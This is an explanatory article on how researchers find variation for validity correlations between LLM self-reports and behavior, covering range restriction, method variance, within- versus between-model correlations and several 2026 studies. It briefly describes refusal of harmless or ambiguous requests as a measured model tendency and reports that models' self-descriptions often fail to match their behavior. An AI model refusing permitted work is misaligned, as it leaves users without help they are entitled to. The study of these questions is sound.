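# Sources of trait variation for validity correlations in language model studies

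## Why a validity correlation needs cases that differ

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in how they tend to behave. One may refuse borderline requests that another answers without comment. A trait is a lasting tendency of this kind that models can have to different degrees, and researchers have tried to measure traits with instruments taken from human psychology. The easiest to use is a questionnaire that the model answers about itself. Testing the model's behavior takes far more work, so it matters whether the questionnaire can replace those tests. That depends on whether, for example, a model's rating of its own caution predicts how cautiously it acts.

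To check whether a test measures a trait such as caution, researchers usually measure the trait by two different methods in a number of cases and see whether the cases that score high by one method also score high by the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores is called a validity correlation. A case is one row in the data. In research on people, each row is a person, and people already differ from one another. One language model at fixed settings shows almost no variation, so the researcher has to find or create it by comparing many models, varying the prompt, altering a model's internal state while it runs, or retraining it. The choice of source affects both how much agreement a study finds and what that agreement is about.

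### Three measures of one trait

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a single trait, risk-taking, which has caution at its low end. It includes an example of each kind of measure relevant here.

A self-report is a model's answers to questions about itself, usually ratings on a scale. One of the two questionnaires, DOSPERT, contains direct questions about willingness to take part in risky activities. The other is a broad personality inventory of the type in which respondents rate statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

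A behavioral measure is a score taken from what the model does in a task. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many face-down cards to turn over. Safe cards earn points, and a loss card deducts points and ends the round. Turning over more cards means taking more risk, so the number of cards turned over measures risk-taking without relying on the player's self-description.

A probe calculates a score from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. Kocielnik and colleagues ranked card layouts by how many cards the model itself tended to turn over, and fitted a logistic classifier to the activations. Such a classifier defines a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the score. They used the direction to push the model toward or away from risk, but this kind of classifier can also score a new prompt.

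### What the correlation requires

The standard measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. For cases with scores $x_i$ by one method and $y_i$ by another, and means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator of the correlation formula grows when cases above the mean on one measure are also above the mean on the other. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and +1. Both use only deviations from the mean, so the correlation depends only on how cases differ from one another.

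The table illustrates this with five invented cases. The behavioral score is the number of cards left face down, so a higher score means more caution. The other columns give four possible sets of self-ratings of caution on a five-point scale.

| Case | Cards left face down | Ratings spread out | Ratings identical | Only E differs | Only B differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
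| B | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 16 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 18 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with cards | | .80 | undefined | .71 | −.71 |

When the ratings vary, the numerator is 16 and the denominator is √(10 × 40) = 20, which gives a correlation of .80. When every case rates itself 4, all the deviations in $x$ are zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the correlation is undefined. This differs from a correlation of zero, which would mean that the ratings vary but behavior does not vary with them. An undefined correlation provides no evidence about whether the two are related, even though behavior in this example varies a good deal.

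The last two columns are closer to what happens in practice, and arguably more dangerous, because the formula does return a number. The whole result depends on a one-point difference in a single rating. The correlation is strongly positive if the one 5 belongs to the most cautious player, and just as strongly negative if it belongs to the least cautious one.

Agreement on one trait is not enough to establish validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both the trait and the procedure for measuring it. Differences that come from the procedure are called method variance, and they can make two scores agree even when the underlying traits have little in common. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring several traits by several methods. Different methods should agree on the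 same trait, and more closely than measures of different traits agree with each other. One of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, fell far short of this standard. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but rated courtesy correlated at only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test, slightly less than the .14 between rated honesty and tested courtesy. For models, the standard means that self-rated caution should correlate with caution in card games, and more strongly than self-rated sociability does. The methods should also be reasonably independent, which is a matter of degree. A probe fitted to a model's own card choices does not provide independent evidence about those choices. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep this logic but correct its statistics, because the original guidelines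 used raw correlations, which measurement error distorts, and included no significance tests.

### One model, almost no differences

The children in the 1934 study differed from one another before anyone measured them. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) did not start with such differences when they gave a 60-item personality inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They wanted to run a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Like a single correlation, factor analysis requires answers that vary.

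They first tried the plain procedure, with no instruction about who was answering, and ran the two GPT models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At 0 the model gives its most probable answer, and higher values allow less probable ones. At each temperature, most items showed no variance, so factor analysis was impossible.

Two devices got them further. One was a persona, a few short statements about a fictional person, which they placed before the questions with the request to answer accordingly. The other was a seeded first answer: the researchers filled in the first item themselves with one of the five options, then let the model complete the other 59 in the same conversation. They collected 100 questionnaires in each of these settings. Even then a few items drew an identical response in all 100, including one from GPT-3.5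 with personas, and had to go. (The questionnaires that did vary failed to reproduce the five-factor structure known from people.)

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) had the same problem with a different method in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*. They collected about 400 completed questionnaires from each of three GPT models, choosing a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each one. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to some items in both of the questionnaires they used still did not vary, so they had to leave the model out of the factor analysis.

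These models are now old. Later evidence is mixed, but models do sometimes vary. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), only two of five models showed considerable variability in their survey answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) covers 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026 and reports that simulated respondents had low variance and resembled one another across models. But in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models each of 300 questions 30 times at temperature 1.0, and answers to every item varied within every model. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models each answered three items twice under identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the pairs.

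Asking a single model the same questions repeatedly often produces some variation in its scores, but this variation comes from random sampling. At fixed settings, a model assigns fixed probabilities to the five answer options, and each run is a draw from them. These probabilities were available for seven of Contreras's models, and for those seven the average over 30 runs matched the score computed directly from the probabilities almost perfectly, with a mean correlation of .999. Thirty runs therefore give a better estimate of one model's score, but they can't serve as 30 cases that differ in the trait.

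Suppose a researcher runs the caution questionnaire 30 times and the card task 30 times, all in separate conversations at the same settings, and pairs the runs in order. The expected validity correlation is zero, even if the model's self-rating describes its behavior perfectly, because nothing connects the two runs in a pair. Putting the questionnaire and task in one conversation connects them, but the rating is then part of the text from which the model produces its choice, so they may agree because the rating influenced the choice.

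In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) calls variation from temperature irrelevant to the measurement. Lin also describes a statistical error it can lead to, in which a study counts 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants and reports confidence intervals that are far too narrow. Contreras avoids this error by weighting the repeated runs so that each model counts once. His main factor analysis uses 15 runs of each of 25 models, for a total of 375 answer sets, and has an effective sample size of 25.

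### An individual or a population

Sühr and colleagues directly ask a question that underlies the choice of weights. Is GPT-4 one individual whose answers to the same prompt vary a little, or is the distribution of possible answers to a prompt a population from which each run draws one respondent? Earlier researchers had used both interpretations, and Sühr and colleagues did too. They treated each model as an individual when they compared its tendency to agree with statements regardless of content with that of about a million people, and as a population when they gave it 100 personas.

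Whether a model is treated as an individual or a population determines whether a test can be validated on it. Psychologists use tests to learn about individuals but validate them on groups, and as Peereboom and colleagues note, nobody can validate an instrument on a single individual. They assume that a model is a population, which makes the statistics possible. This assumption has some support, since a model's training text comes from countless writers and prompts can make it speak in many different ways. But with no persona, GPT-4 Turbo gives the same answer each time to many items, and this lack of variance counts against treating a model without a persona as a population.

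Some evidence favors the other reading. In *Machine individuality* (2026), ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) rated words on 14 scales, producing about 75 million ratings. The analysis set aside what the models had in common, each model's general leaning toward one end of a scale, and random noise. The remaining differences in how particular models rated particular words formed a recognizable pattern for each model. This makes it reasonable to treat a model as a respondent with characteristics of its own. It does not show that those characteristics are traits like caution, since rating words differs from both describing oneself and playing cards.

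The question of what should count as a case may have no general answer and may not need one. A persona study and a comparison of models can both be sound. But researchers have to define the cases in each study, because the correlation is computed across them and their definition determines what the result describes.

### What each source of variation would tell us

The most direct source is a set of different models, each with one score per measure. A correlation across them describes models in general, or at least models like those in the sample. It can show, for example, whether models that rate themselves as more cautious also act more cautiously. In Contreras's comparison of 25 models, self-rated guardedness, his term for a tendency to be cautious and to refuse ambiguous requests, correlated at −.14 with human ratings of how guarded the models' replies were. The 95% interval ran from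 −.49 to +.16, so with only 25 models the relation could be anything from fairly strongly negative to weakly positive. Larger collections exist, such as the 244 models that Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested in *Personality Without Persons?*, but these come from 49 families, and models in the same family are not fully independent cases.

A researcher can also keep one model and vary the conditions around it. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, did this in two ways with each of 11 models. The first was a parameter grid, a set of repeated runs that differ in temperature, random seed and the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Each questionnaire run was paired with a task run at the same settings, so the two scores have at least that in common. A correlation over such a grid shows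 whether incidental changes of setting shift one model's self-description and its choices together. It shows little about caution as a lasting disposition, because no combination of settings is meant to make the model more cautious than another.

Their second method was persona prompting, in which the prompt tells the model to answer or act as a described character. The correlation then measures whether, among the characters one model can play, those who claim to be careful also behave carefully. They may well do so even if the model's self-description without a persona is worthless, because playing a character consistently and describing oneself accurately are different abilities.

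Activation steering leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs. Each steering strength gives one case. A correlation across these cases shows whether steering that raises a single model's self-rated risk-taking also makes it turn over more cards. The researcher can apply the same steering during the questionnaire and the task, whereas no prompt wording guarantees the same influence on both. But the researcher chose the direction, and models may not naturally differ along it.

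Finally, the cases can be fine-tuned variants, which are copies of a model whose weights were changed by further training, ideally to make some copies more cautious than others. A correlation across these copies shows whether both measures detect a difference that the experimenter created, which is useful for detecting the effects of training. A buyer choosing between two companies' models based on their questionnaire scores needs to know whether the measures correlate across models, and a high correlation across personas, steering strengths or trained copies does not establish that.

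## How the source of variation changes the correlation

Two studies can use the same questionnaire and card task and find very different correlations, even if each instrument works equally well in both studies. A simple model from test theory shows how this happens and how large the difference can be.

### A model of two measures

Let $X$ be a self-rating of caution and $Y$ a behavioral score, such as the number of cards left face down. Suppose that each is a sum of three parts:

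$$X = aT + cS + e \qquad\qquad Y = bT + dS + f$$

$T$ is the trait, and $S$ is anything else that the source of variation changes. For instance, a persona written as a careful retired accountant also differs from other personas in age, education and politeness, any of which may affect a score. The terms $e$ and $f$ are chance errors, each affecting only one measure. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are the number of points each score rises when $T$ rises by one unit, and $c$ and $d$ are the equivalents for $S$. The model assumes that $T$, $S$, $e$ and $f$ are uncorrelated across cases.

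The correlation can also be written as the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying $X$ by $Y$ gives nine products, and seven of them average to zero because they combine uncorrelated quantities. The covariance is therefore $ab\,\sigma_T^2 + cd\,\sigma_S^2$, where $\sigma^2$ denotes a variance. The same reasoning gives the variance of each score, and so

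$$r = \frac{ab\,\sigma_T^2 + cd\,\sigma_S^2}{\sqrt{(a^2\sigma_T^2 + c^2\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_e^2)\,(b^2\sigma_T^2 + d^2\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_f^2)}}$$

The four coefficients describe how the instruments respond, while the variances of $T$ and $S$ describe the set of cases. Switching from comparing models to comparing personas changes both variances. The table gives the correlation for six invented sets of cases. In every set, $a = b = 1$, each error variance is 1, and the coefficient of $S$ is 1 or −1 wherever $S$ affects a score.

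| Set of cases | Variance of $T$ | Variance of $S$ | Effect of $S$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 0.25 | 0 | none | .20 |
| Wide range | 4 | 0 | none | .80 |
| Narrow range, shared influence | 0.25 | 1 | raises both scores | .56 |
| Narrow range, one-sided influence | 0.25 | 1 | raises the self-rating only | .15 |
| Narrow range, opposed influence | 0.25 | 1 | raises one score, lowers the other | −.33 |
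| No trait differences | 0 | 1 | raises both scores | .50 |

### Narrow and wide ranges of the trait

Without $S$, the formula reduces to $\sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+1)$. A trait variance of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.25/1.25 = .20 in the narrow set, and a variance of 4 gives 4/5 = .80 in the wide one. The questionnaire and the card task respond to caution in the same way in both sets. The correlations differ because chance error makes up most of the variance in the narrow set and little of it in the wide one.

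Psychologists call it range restriction when a correlation weakens because the sample varies little. An admission test may predict grades only weakly among admitted students because the university has rejected nearly everyone with a low score. Commercial chatbots may also vary little, since companies train them toward a similar ideal of a helpful and careful assistant. A correlation of .20 across such models correctly describes how well one score predicts the other among them, but it's a poor guide to whether questionnaire scores change with caution at all.

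By contrast, correlations rise when researchers take cases from the two ends of a scale and leave out the middle. The psychologist Alfred Binet used this design in 1900, when he compared the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) used simulations to show that this selection inflates correlations, especially moderate ones. If two normally distributed scores correlate at .50 in a population, they correlate at about .62 among people from the top and bottom quarters on one of the scores.

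Selecting extremes makes a real relation easier to detect with a fixed number of cases, which helps when one measure is much easier to collect than the other. A researcher who can run a long behavioral test on only twenty models could give the questionnaire to two hundred, then test the ten highest and ten lowest scorers. This design can show that a relation exists, but it exaggerates the relation's strength. It also can't reveal a curved relation, because it has no cases in the middle.

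Extreme groups also make a test look more reliable than it is. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not chance error. In an example by Preacher and colleagues, a 15-item scale has a reliability of .81 in the whole population and .88 in the top and bottom quarters combined, but only .35 within either of those quarters. Similarly, a questionnaire given to reckless and timid personas could look highly reliable but be no use for distinguishing one timid persona from another.

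If the researcher selected cases by their scores on $X$, a standard formula recovers the correlation in the full population. Let $r_s$ be the correlation among the selected cases, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of $X$ in the population divided by its standard deviation among the selected cases. Then

$$r = \frac{r_s\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r_s^2\,(u^2-1)}}$$

For the outer quarters, this brings .62 back to .50. The same formula can't convert a correlation across personas into the one to expect across ordinary models, because it assumes that the researcher only picked cases by their scores, whereas a persona changes the trait itself. In the table, the standard deviation of $X$ in the narrow set is half that in the wide set, so $u$ is .5. The formula then turns the wide set's .80 into .55, but the correct value for the narrow set is .20.

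Reporting slopes helps only in part. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, notes that selecting on $X$ inflates the correlation but leaves the regression slope of $Y$ on $X$ unbiased. When the researcher changes the trait, the slope also changes, from .20 to .80 in the example, because chance error in the self-rating matters less in the wide set. Preacher and colleagues suggest that their warning also applies to experiments. If an experimenter compares no distraction with heavy distraction, the standardized effect holds for those two levels and may not apply to others.

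### When something else moves the scores

The shared influence in the table raises the correlation from .20 to (0.25 + 1)/2.25 = .56, although the trait varies no more than before. Even with no trait differences, the same influence produces a correlation of .50. When $S$ affects only the self-rating, it adds noise and lowers the correlation to 0.25/√(2.25 × 1.25) = .15.

In research on people, the shared influence is often method variance, which psychologists call common method variance when it affects both measures. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, use an equation much like the one above, with one term for traits and one for methods, and fill it in with averages from an earlier analysis of 70 studies. In attitude measures, about 30% of the variance came from the trait and 41% from the method. At those values, the measures of two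 perfectly correlated attitudes would correlate at only .52, and the measures of two unrelated attitudes would correlate at .23. They also cite comparisons in which one variable explained about 35% of the variance in another when method variance was present (a correlation of roughly .59) and about 11% when researchers had controlled it (roughly .33).

A questionnaire and a card game share less method than two questionnaires do. But in studies that create their own cases, the source of variation can itself influence both measures, because the same persona text or system prompt may precede both the questionnaire and the task.

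The parameter-grid study by Kocielnik and colleagues has a problem of this kind. They varied not only temperature, seed and system prompt but also the policy named in the questionnaire. In the card game, for example, some items were about intending to avoid losses and others about intending to seek gains. The behavioral score measured how closely the model then followed the named policy. Each model supplied 54 cases, one for each combination of 27 settings and two policies. In three of the four tasks, the cases formed two separate clusters, one for each policy, and the correlation mostly reflected the distance between them. The card game was the only task in which self-report and behavior also rose together within each cluster.

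One of those three tasks was a word-pairing test for social stereotypes, where the correlation was −.59. Stronger stated intentions to follow the named policy went with pairings that followed it less. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias make it worse. The negative correlation could also arise without such an effect, because most models gave highly stereotyped pairings whatever the policy. A model that always does so gets a low score under the policy of sorting without bias and a high score under the policy of following intuition. If its stated intention to sort without bias is also stronger than its stated intention to follow intuition, as seems likely after safety training, the correlation is negative even though its behavior never changed. When Kocielnik and colleagues correlated the change in intention between the two policies with the change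 in the raw bias score, the result was only .16.

### Why correcting for unreliability does not remove $S$

Researchers often adjust a correlation for chance error. The usual correction, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman, divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \, \text{rel}_Y}}$$

In the narrow set without $S$, each measure has a reliability of .20, so the corrected correlation is .20/.20 = 1.00. This is right, because without error both scores would reflect only the trait.

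When the shared influence $S$ is present, repeating the questionnaire with the same persona gives the same $S$ each time, so a reliability estimate based on these repetitions counts $S$ as part of the stable score. Each reliability rises to 1.25/2.25 = .56, and the corrected correlation is again 1.00. Apart from noise, both instruments do measure the same thing, but four-fifths of its variance comes from $S$, so the corrected value doesn't show that they measure caution perfectly. When $S$ affects only one instrument, the reliabilities are .56 and .20, and the corrected correlation is .45. The correction therefore doesn't remove the effect of $S$, whether $S$ inflates the correlation or lowers it.

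Changing the design works better, at least for influences that come from wording. A researcher could describe each character twice in different words and use one description for the questionnaire and the other for the task. The accidental effects of wording would then differ between the two measures and act as ordinary noise. In the example, the raw correlation falls to .25/2.25 = .11. If the researcher also estimates reliability with fresh descriptions, each reliability is .11 and the correction correctly gives 1.00. This design doesn't remove the influence of the accountant's age or politeness, which stay the same however the researcher words the description. For those, Campbell and Fiske's advice to measure other traits as well is more useful, because a shared influence will often make measures of unrelated traits correlate too.

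### Inside one model and between models

Many studies run several models under several personas or settings each, which allows two kinds of correlation between self-ratings and behavior. For a trait such as caution, the between-model correlation uses each model's average scores to measure whether models that rate themselves as more cautious also act more cautiously. The within-model correlation measures whether a single model acts more cautiously under the conditions in which it rates itself as more cautious. Neither correlation determines the other, and they can have opposite signs.

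Suppose that three models have average scores for self-rated caution and cautious behavior of (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2). In every model, a bold persona lowers both scores by one point and a careful persona raises both by one point.

| Model | Bold persona | No persona | Careful persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 7) | (2, 8) | (3, 9) |
| B | (4, 4) | (5, 5) | (6, 6) |
| C | (7, 1) | (8, 2) | (9, 3) |

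The correlation is +1 within each model and −1 across the three model averages, and pooling all nine pairs gives −.80. For each score, the squared deviations sum to 60, with 54 from differences between models and 6 from differences between personas. The products of the deviations sum to −54 between models and +6 within them, so $r$ is −48/60.

The pooled correlation also depends on how strongly the researcher words the personas. If the personas shifted both scores by three points instead of one, the two contributions would cancel and the pooled correlation would be zero. Larger shifts would make it positive, even though the models would be the same.

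Reversals like this occur in real data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) examined whether a model that represents two languages similarly can also apply what it learns from one to the other, using three language models trained on African languages. For the task of finding names in text, the rank correlation between similarity and performance was .37 to .60 within each model, but −.18 when pooled over all 396 combinations of model and language pair. The model with the highest average similarity had the lowest average performance, and this difference between models outweighed the relation within them. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The study isn't about traits, but pooling runs from different models could produce the same reversal in trait studies.

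A regression associated with the economist Yair Mundlak, who published on the problem in 1978, separates the two relations. It splits each self-rating into the model's average and the distance of the particular run from that average. For model $m$ under condition $i$,

$$y_{mi} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{within}}\,(x_{mi} - \bar{x}_m) + \beta_{\text{between}}\,\bar{x}_m + \varepsilon_{mi}$$

In the invented example, $\beta_{\text{within}}$ is +1 and $\beta_{\text{between}}$ is −1. An ordinary regression on the undivided self-rating gives a single slope of −.80, which describes neither relation.

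The split also separates some of the unwanted influences. If a model favors one end of the rating scale under every prompt, subtracting its average removes that response bias from the within-model slope but leaves it in the between-model slope. If every model receives the same personas and reacts to their wording in the same way, the wording can affect the within-model slope but not the between-model slope, because it shifts all the models' averages equally.

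Kocielnik and colleagues used this regression to check their results from 11 models, with all scores standardized. In the stereotype task, the slope for stated intention was −.63 within models but only −.03 between them. In the card game, models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, with a between-model slope of .63 in the expected direction, while the within-model slope was close to zero. This between-model slope deserves some caution because it was one of eight for broad personality traits, and another of the eight was significant in the direction opposite to theory. Between-model slopes also have wide confidence intervals because they rest on only 11 models, even though each analysis used hundreds of observations.

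The regression assigns one within-model slope to all models, which can hide large differences between them. In the same study, the average correlation between self-report and behavior over the parameter grid was +.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pooled slope describes neither model well, so it makes sense to report the separate correlations alongside it.

### Existing and produced differences

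Averages across models usually reflect differences that already exist, whereas personas, steering and further training produce new ones. Lee Cronbach described a similar divide within psychology in his 1957 address *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. Correlational psychologists studied the differences people already had, while experimental psychologists created differences through their treatments and regarded existing ones as a nuisance. Cronbach wanted the two disciplines to combine their methods.

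Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, provide the strongest argument for producing trait differences experimentally. They hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A correlation alone can't establish this, since the set with no trait differences still had a correlation of .50. An experiment comes closer, because if training one copy of a model to be more cautious raises its self-rating, something in the training caused the rise. Among existing models, a cautious one may also be newer, larger or from a different company than a reckless one, and the researcher can't vary these one at a time.

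The experiment still doesn't identify the "something." Training texts that describe a careful assistant may teach the model to call itself careful, whether or not they change its behavior. Activation steering is similarly ambiguous, because a correlation over steering strengths shows that both scores respond to the added direction but not that the direction represents caution. An experimenter can therefore show that something caused both scores to change but misidentify what it was. The requirement that the attribute exist is also harder to meet than it seems, because a researcher can create a scale from timid to reckless characters even if ordinary models don't differ along any such scale.

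The argument for using existing differences is that people who choose or regulate models have to deal with them. Suppose a questionnaire responds well to differences in caution. When an experiment produces those differences, with a trait variance of 4, the questionnaire correlates with behavior at .80. Existing models might have a trait variance of only 0.25 and also differ in how favorably they describe themselves, which lowers the correlation to .15. The questionnaire is then almost useless for telling these models apart, even though the experiment correctly showed that caution affects the answers.

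The opposite mismatch can occur when a questionnaire predicts behavior across today's models entirely through $S$, perhaps because one part of newer models' training makes them describe themselves as careful and a separate part makes them act carefully. A buyer may not mind why the prediction works, but it could fail as soon as a company changes only one of those parts. The buyer couldn't detect that risk from a correlation across existing models.

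### Correlating over statements

A researcher can also keep the model and its settings fixed and vary the statements. Each case is then a questionnaire item, and the correlation measures whether the model acts more in line with the statements it endorses strongly than with those it endorses weakly.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) examined self-report in this way and also across 25 models. They took 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from established questionnaires and reworded them as tendencies in giving advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became one about recommending that people do so. For each statement, a language model wrote 16 short dilemmas in which a user asks for advice, with one option that fits the statement and one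 that goes against it. In one dilemma about impulsiveness, a sale on a dream trip ends in five minutes and the user has not yet checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,262 of the 2,480 remained. Ten other people chose their preferred option in each.

The models rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. They also answered each dilemma 20 times in their own words. They were told to recommend one of the two options, and another language model recorded which one they chose. For the comparison with self-report, Taubenfeld and colleagues kept only dilemmas in which fewer than 70% of people agreed. When nearly everyone prefers the same option, a model may recommend it because it is plainly right, whatever the model's general tendency. The filter was meant to reduce the influence of these obvious right answers, which are a kind of $S$.

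Across models, self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in their advice. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The second finding concerns the models' overall level of impulsiveness, which does not affect a correlation. If every model understated its impulsiveness by the same amount, the validity correlation could still be perfect. The midpoint of a rating scale is also not equivalent to half of a set of dilemmas, since how often models recommend the impulsive option depends on how tempting the dilemmas make it.

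The failure to rank the models is more relevant, though range restriction may account for part of it. In a separate analysis, Taubenfeld and colleagues compared ten models from different series. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, at least 83% of the models' answers, on average, favored the same option. If models give such similar advice, any self-rating may have little variation in behavior to predict.

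Correlating over statements avoids this problem. Twenty-five identical models would differ only by chance, so we couldn't use them to study a between-model correlation, but each could still follow some statements more than others and describe this correctly. Taubenfeld and colleagues found no consistent relation between self-report and behavior across statements either. In several cases, the more strongly a model endorsed a statement, the less often its advice supported it. They treat these negative trends as a sign that self-report doesn't predict behavior, not as a stable reversal. They plot the results without giving correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how much this relation differs between models.

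Some statements describe conduct that almost anyone would approve of, and some dilemmas make one option more attractive than others do. If approval of a statement raised both the self-rating and the advice score, the two would correlate positively within every model, even if no model knew anything distinctive about its own tendencies. A researcher can test for this by subtracting from each score that score's average for the statement across all models. If the remaining differences in a model's self-ratings still predict those in its advice, its self-reports contain information about that particular model.

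## Comparing different models

Developers have released hundreds of language models, and researchers can use these as cases without altering them. Taubenfeld and colleagues did this with 25 models and found that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict the advice they gave. Because the statements the models rated were adapted from questionnaires for people, this may mean that models describe themselves badly, or that human traits such as empathy are a poor way of describing how models differ.

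### A questionnaire about what models do

Contreras tried to rule out the second explanation by writing a questionnaire about the behavior of AI assistants. Its 300 items cover 12 tendencies that earlier research had found to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging, and agreeing too readily with the user. In 240 of the items, the model rates a statement about itself from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." About half of these statements are reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates a low level of the tendency. In the other 60 items, the model reads about a situation and chooses one of four responses. He gave the questionnaire to 25 models from 17 developers, with each item in a new conversation.

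A factor analysis of the rated statements produced five traits, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that measured them most clearly. Responsiveness means adapting to the user's needs, and deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment. Guardedness means caution and refusal, boldness means originality and a willingness to state opinions, and verbosity means adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help. The scales passed the usual internal checks. The models ranked similarly on statements from the same scale, and Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was at least .93 for each scale. The first and last 15 of each model's 30 runs also gave nearly the same scores.

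He measured behavior with 20 everyday requests, four for each trait. One was for restaurant recommendations, which a model could give with or without strong opinions. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies in total. Then 151 people rated 300 of these replies on all five traits, and three language-model judges rated the full set. No judge rated models from its own company.

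| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Highest possible correlation with people | Self-report and people, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .68 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .55 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .78 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .70 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .56 | .71 |
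| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and judges agreed fairly well, so the models behave differently in ways that observers can see. The models' self-reports hardly tracked these differences. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

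The models' self-ratings for guardedness ranged from 2.77 to 4.67, so a narrow range can't explain the result for that trait. A narrow range may have affected the result for deference, where every model scored between 1 and 2.

Verbosity is the partial exception, although its 95% interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-rated verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words in a model's replies, while people's ratings of verbosity correlated with it at .44. Self-rated verbosity was more closely related to how often a model offered to do more (.35). A model that rates itself as verbose may therefore add more unrequested extras without writing much more text.

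### How high the correlations could have been

Noise in the human ratings limits how strongly any self-report can correlate with them. Contreras estimated this noise by splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and correlating the halves across models, with an adjustment because each half contains fewer ratings than the whole. The resulting reliabilities ranged from .31 for deference and verbosity to .62 for guardedness. The ceiling for a correlation is the divisor in Spearman's correction, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For verbosity, it is

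$$\sqrt{.994 \times .31} = .56$$

The observed correlation of .40 is 71% of the ceiling. For guardedness, the ceiling is .78 but the observed correlation is slightly negative, so noisy ratings don't explain the lack of a positive correlation.

However, the behavioral test may have been too broad. The guardedness score averaged ratings of replies to all 20 requests, but Contreras had chosen only four of them to bring out caution. On those four, self-reported guardedness correlated at .35 with human ratings, with an interval from −.05 to .62. This is weak evidence because each model had only six to nine ratings on those requests. Still, a longer test made up of risky or ambiguous requests might reveal a relation that did not appear here.

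The self-reports were almost perfectly reliable, but that reliability comes from repeating the same statements in the same format. The 60 situation items covered the same tendencies but produced an unrelated ranking of the models, with a mean correlation of −.07 between the two formats. A model's self-description depends heavily on how the researcher asks for it, so some of the gap between questionnaire and behavior may be due to the difference in format.

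### When model judges agree with self-reports

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings and at only .18 with people's. One possibility is that all three scores reflect the same trait with different amounts of noise. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the correlations of self-reports, judges' ratings and human ratings with that trait, none of them negative. If nothing else connects the scores, then

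$$r_{\text{self, judges}} = ab \qquad r_{\text{judges, people}} = bc \qquad r_{\text{self, people}} = ac$$

Multiplying the first two correlations gives $ab^2c$, which can't be larger than $ac$ because $b^2$ is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings, $ac$, should therefore be at least .53 × .59 = .31, but it was .18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the shortfall, because it lowers $c$, which is a factor of both $ab^2c$ and $ac$.

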